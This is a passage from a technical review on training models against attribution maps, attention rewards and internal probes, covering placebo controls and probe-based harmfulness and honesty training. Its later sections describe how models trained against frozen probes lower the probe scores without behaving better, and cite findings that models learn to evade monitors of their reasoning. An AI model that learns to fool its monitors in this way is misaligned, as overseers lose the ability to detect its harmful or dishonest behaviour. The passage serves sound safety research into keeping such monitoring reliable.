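| Ordinary | 0.70 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.10 |
| Shuffled background | 0.77 / 0.38 | 0.56 / 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.08 |
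| GradMask | 0.74 / 0.57 | 0.49 / 0.17 |
| *Right for the Right Reasons* | 0.57 / 0.38 | 0.21 / 0.11 |

Better maps went with better generalization on an artificial data set where the shortcut was a box in the corner, but not on the X-rays. For pneumonia, ActDiff generalized best, though its map was slightly worse than the ordinary network's. GradMask had the best map, but its AUROC of 0.49 is no better than guessing. That looks like an improvement only because the ordinary network relied on the shortcut and did much worse than guessing.

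A likely reason is that a map shows where a network finds evidence but not what the evidence is. Two hospitals' X-rays may differ in contrast across the whole picture, including the lungs, so a network can use the contrast inside the marked region and still have a perfect map. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't remove such clues. They also tested only small medical data sets with large shifts, so the link between maps and generalization may be stronger elsewhere.

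*Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) made the broadest comparison of methods and losses, using photographs of everyday objects. The Energy loss, which maximizes the share of attribution inside a hand-drawn box, gave the best balance of localization and accuracy. Zhou and colleagues measured a similar share for planted shortcuts, but the Energy loss counts only positive scores.

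Multiplying all the scores by the same number leaves this share unchanged, so a network can't improve it just by shrinking its logits. The loss also doesn't require the map to fill the box. When Rao and colleagues enlarged the boxes by up to 50%, this loss worked almost as well as before, while a loss that rewarded filling the box did markedly worse.

The results also depended on the type of network. B-cos networks, whose design lets a map break each logit down exactly into pixel contributions, reached a share of 71.7% and an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 79.4%, compared with 55.8% and 69.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Some networks improved in both localization and accuracy, but usually one improved while the other got worse. The test photographs had the same kinds of background as the training ones, so the background remained a useful clue.

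The most convincing result in this comparison comes from Waterbirds-100. In its training images, every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, so the bird and background labels are identical. Rao and colleagues trained one set of networks to use the bird and another to use the background, with bounding boxes for only 1% of the images. On test images of waterbirds on land, accuracy in classifying the bird rose from 43.4% to 56.1% in the first set, and accuracy in classifying the background rose from 56.6% to 62.8% in the second.

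On each of these test images, a network that gets the bird right gets the background wrong, so the two starting figures add up to 100%. A general regularization effect could raise one figure only by lowering the other. Here, reversing the boxes reversed the direction of the change, whereas inverting the human maps on VQA-CP changed almost nothing.

### Attention as a reward

Recent work mostly uses attention instead of gradients. In a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, attention weights control how much information each text token takes from each part of the image. These weights are easy to read but can be a poor guide to which parts matter. When Selvaraju and colleagues supervised UpDn's attention in 2019, accuracy on VQA-CP stayed at 39.4%. The attention weights had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with the effect of hiding each object, compared with 0.48 for gradients.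 UpDn computes attention once, early in the model, while current models compute it in every layer, so the result may not apply to them.

*Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026), one of the better-controlled recent studies, rewards a model for attending to the objects it mentions in its written reasoning. The reward is part of GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Across 25 benchmarks, this reward did better than rewarding attention to the centre of the image or to objects named in the question, so the gain doesn't come from a general preference for central objects.

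Both controls carry some information, however, because the centre of a photograph often contains the relevant object. After training, the model also wrote shorter reasoning that referred to larger regions. If the reward counts the share of attention inside a region, the model can easily raise the reward by mentioning larger objects. A region that covers 60% of the image receives 60% of the attention even when attention is spread evenly.

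*Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has a similar weakness. Its reward is the share of attention on non-white pixels, so evenly spread attention would score 0.9 on an image that is 90% non-white.

Other studies restrict the attention signal to correct answers. *GRIT* (2026) does this so that good attention can't make up for a wrong answer. *Attend to Evidence* (2026), which trains attention towards boxes around the evidence, found that scores fell when it applied the loss to wrong answers too. That comparison kept the boxes in the same places, so it can't show whether their positions matter.

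*Do MLLMs Really See It* (2026) reports the result that most needs a random control. Models trained only on a reward for attention did about as well as models also rewarded for correct answers. The attention target may be very informative, but reinforcement learning can also improve scores when the reward contains no information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave the language model OLMo-2 random rewards. Of 16 runs on shuffled maths questions, 2 gained more than ten points and 6 collapsed to 5% accuracy or less. One run ended at 55.5%, while another reached 50.0% partway through and finished at 4.5%.

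Gradient-based maps are still used. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) trained image classifiers so that the difference between their maps for the two classes matched human annotations. AUROC for detecting synthetic faces rose from 0.602 to 0.651, but performance on the paper's other tasks didn't improve.

In language models, attribution can be used to decide which tokens get credit for a good answer. *Grad2Reward* (2026) uses a second model to judge the answer, computes gradient times input for that judge, and divides the reward among the answer's tokens accordingly. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) gives the 40% of tokens with the highest attribution 1.5 times the weight of the others. A natural control for both would be to shuffle the scores among the tokens of each answer, which keeps the same set of weights but assigns them to the wrong tokens.

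Two studies of written explanations have controls that would also suit attribution maps. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) fine-tunes a language model on labels with explanations, then replaces the explanations with random tokens. Training with random tokens still beats training on labels alone, so part of the gain does not come from the explanations' content, though real explanations do better still. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) trains models to state which information influenced their answers. Its control gives each example the statement from another, randomly chosen example, which preserves the format but breaks the link between statement and example.

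### The placebo run

A developer can turn these controls into a test of any map-based loss or reward. A placebo run repeats the training with maps that contain no information about what the model should use, and the developer credits the real maps only with the difference:

$$\text{credit} = \text{score with real maps} - \text{score with placebo maps}$$

On VQA-CP, HINT gains 48.2 − 40.1 = 8.1 points over ordinary training, but its credit is 48.2 − 48.1 = 0.1 points.

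The placebo maps should resemble the real maps in everything except the information they carry about each image. Independent random scores for each pixel are a poor substitute for a smooth human map, because they may be harder for the model to match. Giving each image another image's map keeps the smoothness, the size of the marked area and the usual concentration near the centre. It also makes the test stricter, because the placebo maps then provide any benefit that comes from marking the centre.

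The two signals also have to be equally strong. A developer can scale the placebo term so that its gradient has the same average length as the real term's, and spend the same effort tuning both. Wu and Mooney compared their loss weights on the VQA-CP test set itself. If a developer compares loss weights on the test set only for the real maps, part of the real maps' apparent advantage will come from the extra tuning.

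These runs test the target maps that the developer supplies. To test the tool, the developer keeps the real targets but computes the model's own map on a copy that shares its current early layers and has fixed random weights in the decision layers. The loss on this map then trains the early layers but not the real decision layers. If training works just as well, the benefit didn't depend on the tool's link to the decision. Guided backpropagation would probably show little difference, because its maps barely depend on those layers.

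The developer needs ordinary training as a third condition, because a placebo can do harm. The results from visual question answering include three different patterns:

| Result | Example | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Real maps beat both the placebo and no maps | *VisFIS* on new data | Evidence for the maps |
| Real maps and the placebo both beat no maps equally | HINT on VQA-CP | The gain is regularization |
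| Real maps beat the placebo, but no maps is best | HINT on VQA v2 | The placebo did more harm |

The case for the maps is stronger if reversing them also reverses the model's behaviour, as on Waterbirds-100, and if changing the suspected shortcut in an image affects the model less after real training than after the placebo. A higher test score is weak evidence when the test set reverses the shortcut, because a model can score higher there merely by no longer using it. The developer should then also test on data without the shortcut, where such a model gains no advantage.

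Beating the placebo shows that the information in the maps helped, but it might help just as much without an attribution method. In the heart experiment, shuffling the pixels outside the marked region gave an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.74 for GradMask. Comparing the tool with a method that uses the annotations directly, as shuffling does, shows whether the tool itself adds anything.

These comparisons need more than one run per condition. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of $s$ and each condition has $n$ runs, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is $s\sqrt{2/n}$. With $s = 4$ points, the spread that Rao and colleagues report for the Energy loss on waterbirds on land, four runs per condition give a standard error of 2.8 points, so a difference of less than about 6 points could easily be chance. With sixteen runs, that threshold falls to about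 3 points. Reinforcement learning may need many more runs, since random rewards alone can move a run by tens of points in either direction.

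## Language models trained on probe scores

When training lowers a probe's score, the model may be behaving better, or its activations may have changed so that the probe no longer detects the bad behaviour. Developers need to know which, because they also use probes to monitor finished models, and a probe that misses bad behaviour gives false reassurance. Researchers have used probe scores as a loss term, as a reward and as labels for training data, on language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Most of these experiments improved behaviour at least a little. The clearest failure came from using frozen probes in the loss.

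### Frozen and updated probes in the loss

The most detailed experiment with a probe in the loss is *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, from September 2026. The researchers started with two models that comply with harmful requests: a version of Llama 3 8B without its usual refusals, and Mistral 7B, which never had any. They used a third model, Qwen3-14B, to study honesty. At each training step, the current model answers 16 prompts, half of them chosen to bring out the unwanted behaviour, and the probes score every token of the answers. The loss is

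$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\, 1 + z_k(h_t)\big) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_\theta\big)$$

Here $T$ is the set of answer tokens, $h_t$ denotes the activations at token $t$, and $z_k$ is the score of probe $k$, which is positive when the probe detects harm or dishonesty. The first part is a hinge loss, which is zero for scores of −1 or lower. A score of 2 adds 3 to the sum, and a score of −0.4 adds 0.6. The second part, the KL divergence, measures how far the model's token predictions on ordinary, harmless conversations have moved from the original model's. This discourages lowering the probe scores by damaging the model in general. The weight $\beta$ was 4 for Llama and 16 for the other two models.

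The researchers compared several probe designs, including a single linear probe and a set of 16 non-linear probes that flags a token if any of the 16 fires. They either froze the probes, updated them after every training step, or refitted them from scratch after every step.

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. A separate language model scores harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on how useful an answer would be to someone with harmful aims. The next table gives the scores on 40 further requests that were not used to choose which version of each model to keep.

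| Probes used in training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Linear, frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Linear, continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Linear, refitted from scratch | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 16 non-linear, frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 16 non-linear, continuously updated | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 16 non-linear, refitted from scratch | 0.05 | 0.22 |

The difference between frozen and updated probes is large enough to trust, but the smaller differences are not. The Llama model trained with an updated linear probe scored 0.22 in the first evaluation and 0.35 in a second evaluation on the same 40 requests.

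The frozen probes failed because training could lower every answer's score without bringing harmful and harmless answers closer together. For a single linear probe, the gradient of the hinge loss with respect to a token's activations points along the probe's weights $w$ for every token that still scores above −1, so training pushes all these tokens in the same direction. Suppose harmful answers score 2 and harmless ones −2. A shift that lowers every score by 3.5 moves them to −1.5 and −5.5. The loss is then zero and the probe flags nothing, but the two kinds of answer are as far apart as before. The researchers saw the average scores of harmful and harmless answers fall together until the harmful ones crossed the boundary.

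Refitting undoes such a shift, because the probe's constant $b$ can rise by 3.5. The new probe again separates the labelled examples as the current model represents them. The model's own answers then get low scores only if they resemble the harmless examples, and writing harmless answers may be the most direct way to achieve that. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it separately.

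The updated probes also rotated by up to about 90 degrees from their starting direction, but some of this rotation may come from fitting the probes rather than from changes in the model. Before any training against the probes, Wehner and Fritz's study of toxicity found an average cosine similarity of 0.25, an angle of about 76 degrees, between linear probes fitted to different samples of the same data.

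### Honesty and side effects

The researchers measured honesty with 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark in which a model states its beliefs and is then pressured to contradict them. The honesty score is the share of prompts on which the model doesn't contradict its stated belief. Qwen3-14B's score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with an updated linear probe, 0.70 with 16 non-linear probes and 0.75 with 16 linear ones. Before training, for example, the model wrote an article, with invented whistleblowers, claiming that Tyrannosaurus rex was a hoax. After training, it said that the fossil evidence was overwhelming.

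These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the version with the highest honesty score from up to 30 training steps, using the same 100 prompts that gave the final score. With 100 prompts, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.05, so the highest of 30 independent scores would be about 0.10 above the average by chance. The effect here is smaller, because the scores all came from the same prompts and so weren't independent. The honesty results also cover only updated probes, so they can't show that updating was necessary.

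In the harmfulness runs, answers with lower scores weren't always sensible. The models trained with updated probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests and often reinterpreted the request instead. One model, asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, gave a recipe for a "bomb" chicken dish. Other answers looked like compliance but contained nothing usable, and many were broken text, especially from Mistral. One model began a numbered list and counted to 61 without writing any items. The judge gives broken text a low harmfulness score, so the score alone can't distinguish a model that has learned to decline from one that produces broken text on certain topics. Answers in the honesty runs stayed coherent.

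The probe loss specifies what to avoid but not what to write instead. Like any penalty on a probe's score, it trains only the layers up to the one the probe reads, which is layer 19 for the harmfulness probe. The later layers get a gradient only from the KL term.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) can use the same labels without a probe, so comparing the two methods helps show what the probe adds. DPO trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. On Mistral, training with updated probes balanced safety and general ability better than DPO when there were few labelled pairs, but DPO caught up at 5,000 pairs. Training with probes refitted to shuffled labels after every step would be a useful further control. It would show how much of the drop in harmfulness comes from disturbing the model rather than from the information about harm in the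 probe's scores. Disturbing the model could explain some of the drop, because so many of the answers are broken text.

The safety gains were also fragile. Further fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations raised the harmfulness of the Llama model trained with 16 updated probes from 0.09 to 0.83. The ordinary Llama 3 8B, whose safety training taught it to refuse, stayed at about 0.12.

### What a refitted probe still detects

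After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes. In models trained against probes that were updated during training, the new probes reached an AUROC of 0.85–0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88–0.89 in the starting models, and 0.98–0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. The researchers conclude that training against probes need not prevent a developer from monitoring the model later.

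The result is encouraging but limited. New probes did equally well on the models trained with frozen probes (0.85–0.90), which had remained harmful. A high score after refitting therefore shows that the information is still in the model, not that the behaviour has improved. The test examples also came from fixed data sets, so they don't show whether a probe would detect the trained model's own remaining lies. On MASK, where the honesty gains occurred, new probes had an AUROC of only 0.69–0.72. Training explains little of this weakness, since new probes reached only 0.73 on the original model.

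The training was also short, at 50 steps with 16 answers each. A large reinforcement learning run would use far more than these 800 answers. When the researchers refitted the probes from scratch after every step, some later layers became harder to read, and this problem might get worse over a longer run.

### Probes as loss terms and as labels

Wehner and Fritz compared two ways of training Gemma-3-1B with a toxicity probe. One put a frozen probe in the loss, and the other used the same kind of probe to produce preference labels. After training, they tested the probe used in training, two held-out probes, and two new probes fitted to the trained model. The last three columns of the table give the AUROC.

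| Training method | Toxic replies | Training probe | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on toxic comments | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| The same, with one probe in the loss | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| DPO, labels from a text classifier | 11% | not used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, labels from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |

The original model gave toxic replies to 22–23% of the prompts, so the probe in the loss only slightly reduced the harm from training on toxic text. DPO lowered toxicity with either kind of label. The run that used no probe had the lowest AUROC, so a monitor can lose accuracy even if nobody trains against it. A developer therefore needs to compare a probe-based method with ordinary training for the same purpose to find out how much damage the method does.

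Wehner and Fritz conclude that the training method determines whether a probe still works after training. They suggest that DPO with probe labels encourages the model to keep the features that separate good replies from bad ones. That is possible, but in both DPO runs the model learns only from pairs of texts, and the runs differ only in which text of each pair counts as better. The evidence for the conclusion is also weak, because they trained each version once and measured toxicity rates on 100 prompts, so the difference between 38% and 35% is three replies. If they measured AUROC on 100 replies, about 11 of them toxic (a rate of 11%), a value of 0.87 would have a standard error of about 0.07.

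They also tried ten probes instead of one. With DPO, this raised the held-out AUROC from 0.938 to 0.994 but didn't reduce toxicity further. Since refitting a probe usually restored most of its accuracy, they see little practical need for ensembles.

### Rewards from a frozen copy

In the hallucination study by Prasad and colleagues, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so only a change in the text can change the score. The model could still learn to write corrections that score higher than they should, so the researchers multiplied the probe score by ratings for clarity and relevance.

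The headline result is 58% fewer hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B, but only 10 percentage points of that come from the trained model making fewer false claims to begin with. Another 35 come from inserting corrections into the answer while the model is still writing it, which makes later mistakes less likely, and 13 come from the corrections themselves. According to Prasad and colleagues' summary of the work, inserting the untrained model's corrections already gives a reduction of about 25 points by preventing later mistakes.

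The most useful checks after training tested whether the model had earned the reward without becoming more accurate. A model can avoid false claims by making fewer claims, but the trained model made almost as many per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6). In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, another language model selected the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, so training had apparently not made the writing worse. The reward probes also selected equally good corrections whether they were run on the frozen copy or the trained model.

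Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, both labelled the examples used to fit the probes and graded the final answers, so the main measure of success is not fully independent of the probes. If Gemini consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the probes learn the mistake and the final grades repeat it. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

### Removing an unwanted concept from the reward

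Probe scores can also correct an existing reward. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, begin with the preference data and look for concepts that a model might learn from it by accident. They use features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find concepts that are more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. If $r$ is the original reward and $s_u$ is a probe's or feature's score for an unwanted concept $u$, the corrected reward is

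$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s_u(x,y)$$

In theory, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the weight of a KL penalty. Suppose two answers are equally likely and equally good, but one earns an extra point of reward for bold type. With $\beta = 0.5$, training would make that answer $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. If $s_u$ is also one point higher for that answer, $\lambda = 1$ cancels the advantage, and $\lambda = 2$ makes the plain-text answer about 7.4 times as likely as the bold one.

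This approach allows an unusually strong check before training, because it predicts what the model will learn. Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a public preference data set, and compared the predictions with the actual changes in the model's answers. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in those changes ($R^2 = 0.9$) for concepts across the whole data set, and 58% for concepts tied to particular kinds of prompt. One prediction was that training on the data would make the model comply with unsafe requests, and after ordinary training it did refuse fewer of them. Across models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, correcting the reward restored refusals of harmful requests more consistently than the other methods they tried, generally without increasing refusals of harmless ones.

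When Bhalla and colleagues targeted one kind of formatting, such as bold, the model often used fewer tables and emojis too. A linear probe fitted to one format seemed to detect decorative formatting in general. Using SAE features instead caused fewer side effects but also removed less of the targeted format. A simple text search can count formatting, so these results don't depend on another probe or a judge. Of four problems tied to particular prompts, such as flattering users who propose physics theories, only invented web links fell by a statistically reliable amount.

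They also found a case where training weakened a tool. A refusal vector is a direction that makes a model refuse when it is added to the model's activations. When they added this vector to the preferred answers during training, it had less effect on the finished model. Even a newly computed vector was somewhat weaker than before. Adding the vector to the rejected answers instead left a more usable refusal vector.

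The checks in the four studies differ most before training:

| Study | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* | Accuracy on the starting model | Judged behaviour, types of answer, general ability, refitted probes |
| Wehner and Fritz | Accuracy by layer, similarity between probes | Text classifier, held-out and refitted probes, prediction of ordinary text |
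| Prasad and colleagues | Accuracy, calibration, scores on sample texts | Fact-checking with web search, number of claims, blind comparison, probes on the trained model |
| Bhalla and colleagues | Concepts in the data, predicted changes | Text search, judged behaviour, side effects, strength of the refusal vector |

A probe's accuracy before training did not predict well how effective training on its scores would be. In the first study, the linear and non-linear probes separated harmful from harmless text about equally well on the starting models, but training with the updated non-linear probes usually left less harmful behaviour.

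### The dispute over training on internals

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in 2025 that developers may train on a model's output, but never on the method that produced it or on what an interpretability technique, such as a probe, finds when examining that method. The underlying reason, which Eliezer Yudkowsky gave in 2022, is that training against a detector of bad thoughts favours both better thoughts and bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

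Part of the argument is that if a developer trains only on behaviour, the model's written reasoning and its activations can still provide independent evidence. If training also uses the activations, a clean reading from them is weaker evidence. Wehner and Fritz cite a related problem with written reasoning. *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that models can learn to evade a monitor of their written reasoning if training penalizes what the monitor finds.

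Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in February 2026 for studying training on probe scores. All training optimises an imperfect proxy for what developers want, and he sees no reason in principle to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on activations. Activations might also reveal things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being watched. He doesn't claim that developers should already train their most advanced models this way, and he doubts that interpretability has yet proved reliable enough to serve as the final safety test that critics want to protect.

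Nanda was more worried about regularly refitted probes than about frozen ones. He expected refitting to make the method more effective but also to produce models that are harder to probe. The September 2026 experiment supports his prediction about effectiveness. Its results on whether models become harder to probe are mostly reassuring, but they cover only 50 training steps, and Nanda is worried about the eventual effect of continued training on probe scores.

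Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, accepts the argument against training ordinary language models on the output of interpretability tools, but thinks it might not apply to a different design. He uses compassion as an example. People can feel bad because they believe a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must turn a belief into a reward. Wanting the friend to be well doesn't directly rewrite the belief, because the brain updates beliefs and desires in separate ways. Similarly, training an AI system on its internals might be safer if the reward changed what the system wants but couldn't directly change the part that the tool reads. Byrnes doesn't think this would be foolproof, because if the system happens to find a deceptive plan that the tool misses, the reward can still make that plan more common.

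The frozen copy used by Prasad and colleagues meets part of this condition, since the reward can't change how the probe reads a given text. It has the same weakness, because the reward reinforces any text that fools the probe. Goodfire, which employs Prasad and colleagues and so has a commercial interest in the approach, defends it in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. The company concedes that simply training through a probe teaches the model to fool the probe. It proposes training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another, which works only if the two sets don't fail together.

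*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* suggests another compromise, in which a company evaluates the model as it was before such training and keeps that version publicly available. This protects the evaluation, but it can't reveal faults that the training introduces.

In the experiments so far, some models improved and remained readable, which counts against the strongest version of the prohibition. The experiments don't show whether heavy training would lead models to hide deception. Earlier work, including Cundy and Gleave's on lie detectors, found that training with a detector can produce either honesty or evasion, depending on the detector and the training method.

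### Checks during and after training

A developer who trains a model on probe scores needs a measure of behaviour that doesn't come from the probe. In the frozen-probe runs, the probe loss reached zero, and only the judge's scores showed that the models were still harmful. A text search, a fact-checker or a test with a planted behaviour can also provide this measure. It should use different labels from those used to fit the probe, and the final result should come from different prompts from those used to choose the best version of the model.

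A held-out probe, one that training never uses, can show whether the damage extends beyond the training probe. Suppose training shifts the activations by a distance $s$ against a probe with weights $w$. For a held-out probe with weights $w'$, the score becomes

$$w' \cdot \Big(h - s\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}\Big) + b' = w' \cdot h + b' - s\,\lVert w' \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two probes. With a cosine of 0.25, as in Wehner and Fritz's study, and weights of equal length, the held-out probe's score falls a quarter as far as the training probe's. Probes fitted to similar data can therefore fail together to some extent, so it is better to fit the held-out one to other data or to another layer. It also has to stay out of every decision during training. If a developer keeps whichever of 30 versions looks best to the held-out probe, the probe has become a weak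 training signal.

For this check, the developer should record both AUROC and how many known bad answers the probe still flags at its original threshold. A shift that lowers every score equally leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged, so AUROC stays the same even if the probe no longer flags anything.

Refitting a probe from scratch tests whether the information is still in the activations. In the invented lie detector example from earlier, the score fell to zero while the model went on lying. A new probe with weights near (1, 2) could still find the lie, because those weights match the combination that produces it. But a refitted probe may also succeed just by recognizing wording, as probes on random networks do. The test is more informative if it uses the trained model's own answers, with labels from the independent measure, and compares the refitted probe with a probe on a model that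 had ordinary training.

| Bad behaviour, measured independently | Held-out probe | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Still works | Works | Behaviour has improved and monitoring survives |
| Unchanged | Fails | Works | Activations have shifted, as with the frozen probes |
| Unchanged | Fails | Fails | The behaviour has become harder to read |
| Falls | Fails | Fails | Behaviour may have improved, but probes can no longer confirm it |

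A developer should run the first two checks throughout training and stop if the training probe's score falls while the behaviour stays the same. In the frozen-probe run on Llama, the shift was visible within the first five steps. Refitting takes longer, so the developer can do it at intervals.

All three checks require knowing which answers are bad. This is easy for toxicity, which a text classifier can detect, and possible for false claims that someone can look up. It is hardest when a model lies about its own beliefs, which is also where a probe would be most valuable as a training signal. In that case, a developer can first try the procedure on a model that has been made to tell a known lie, training it against the probe and then testing whether it still tells the lie.
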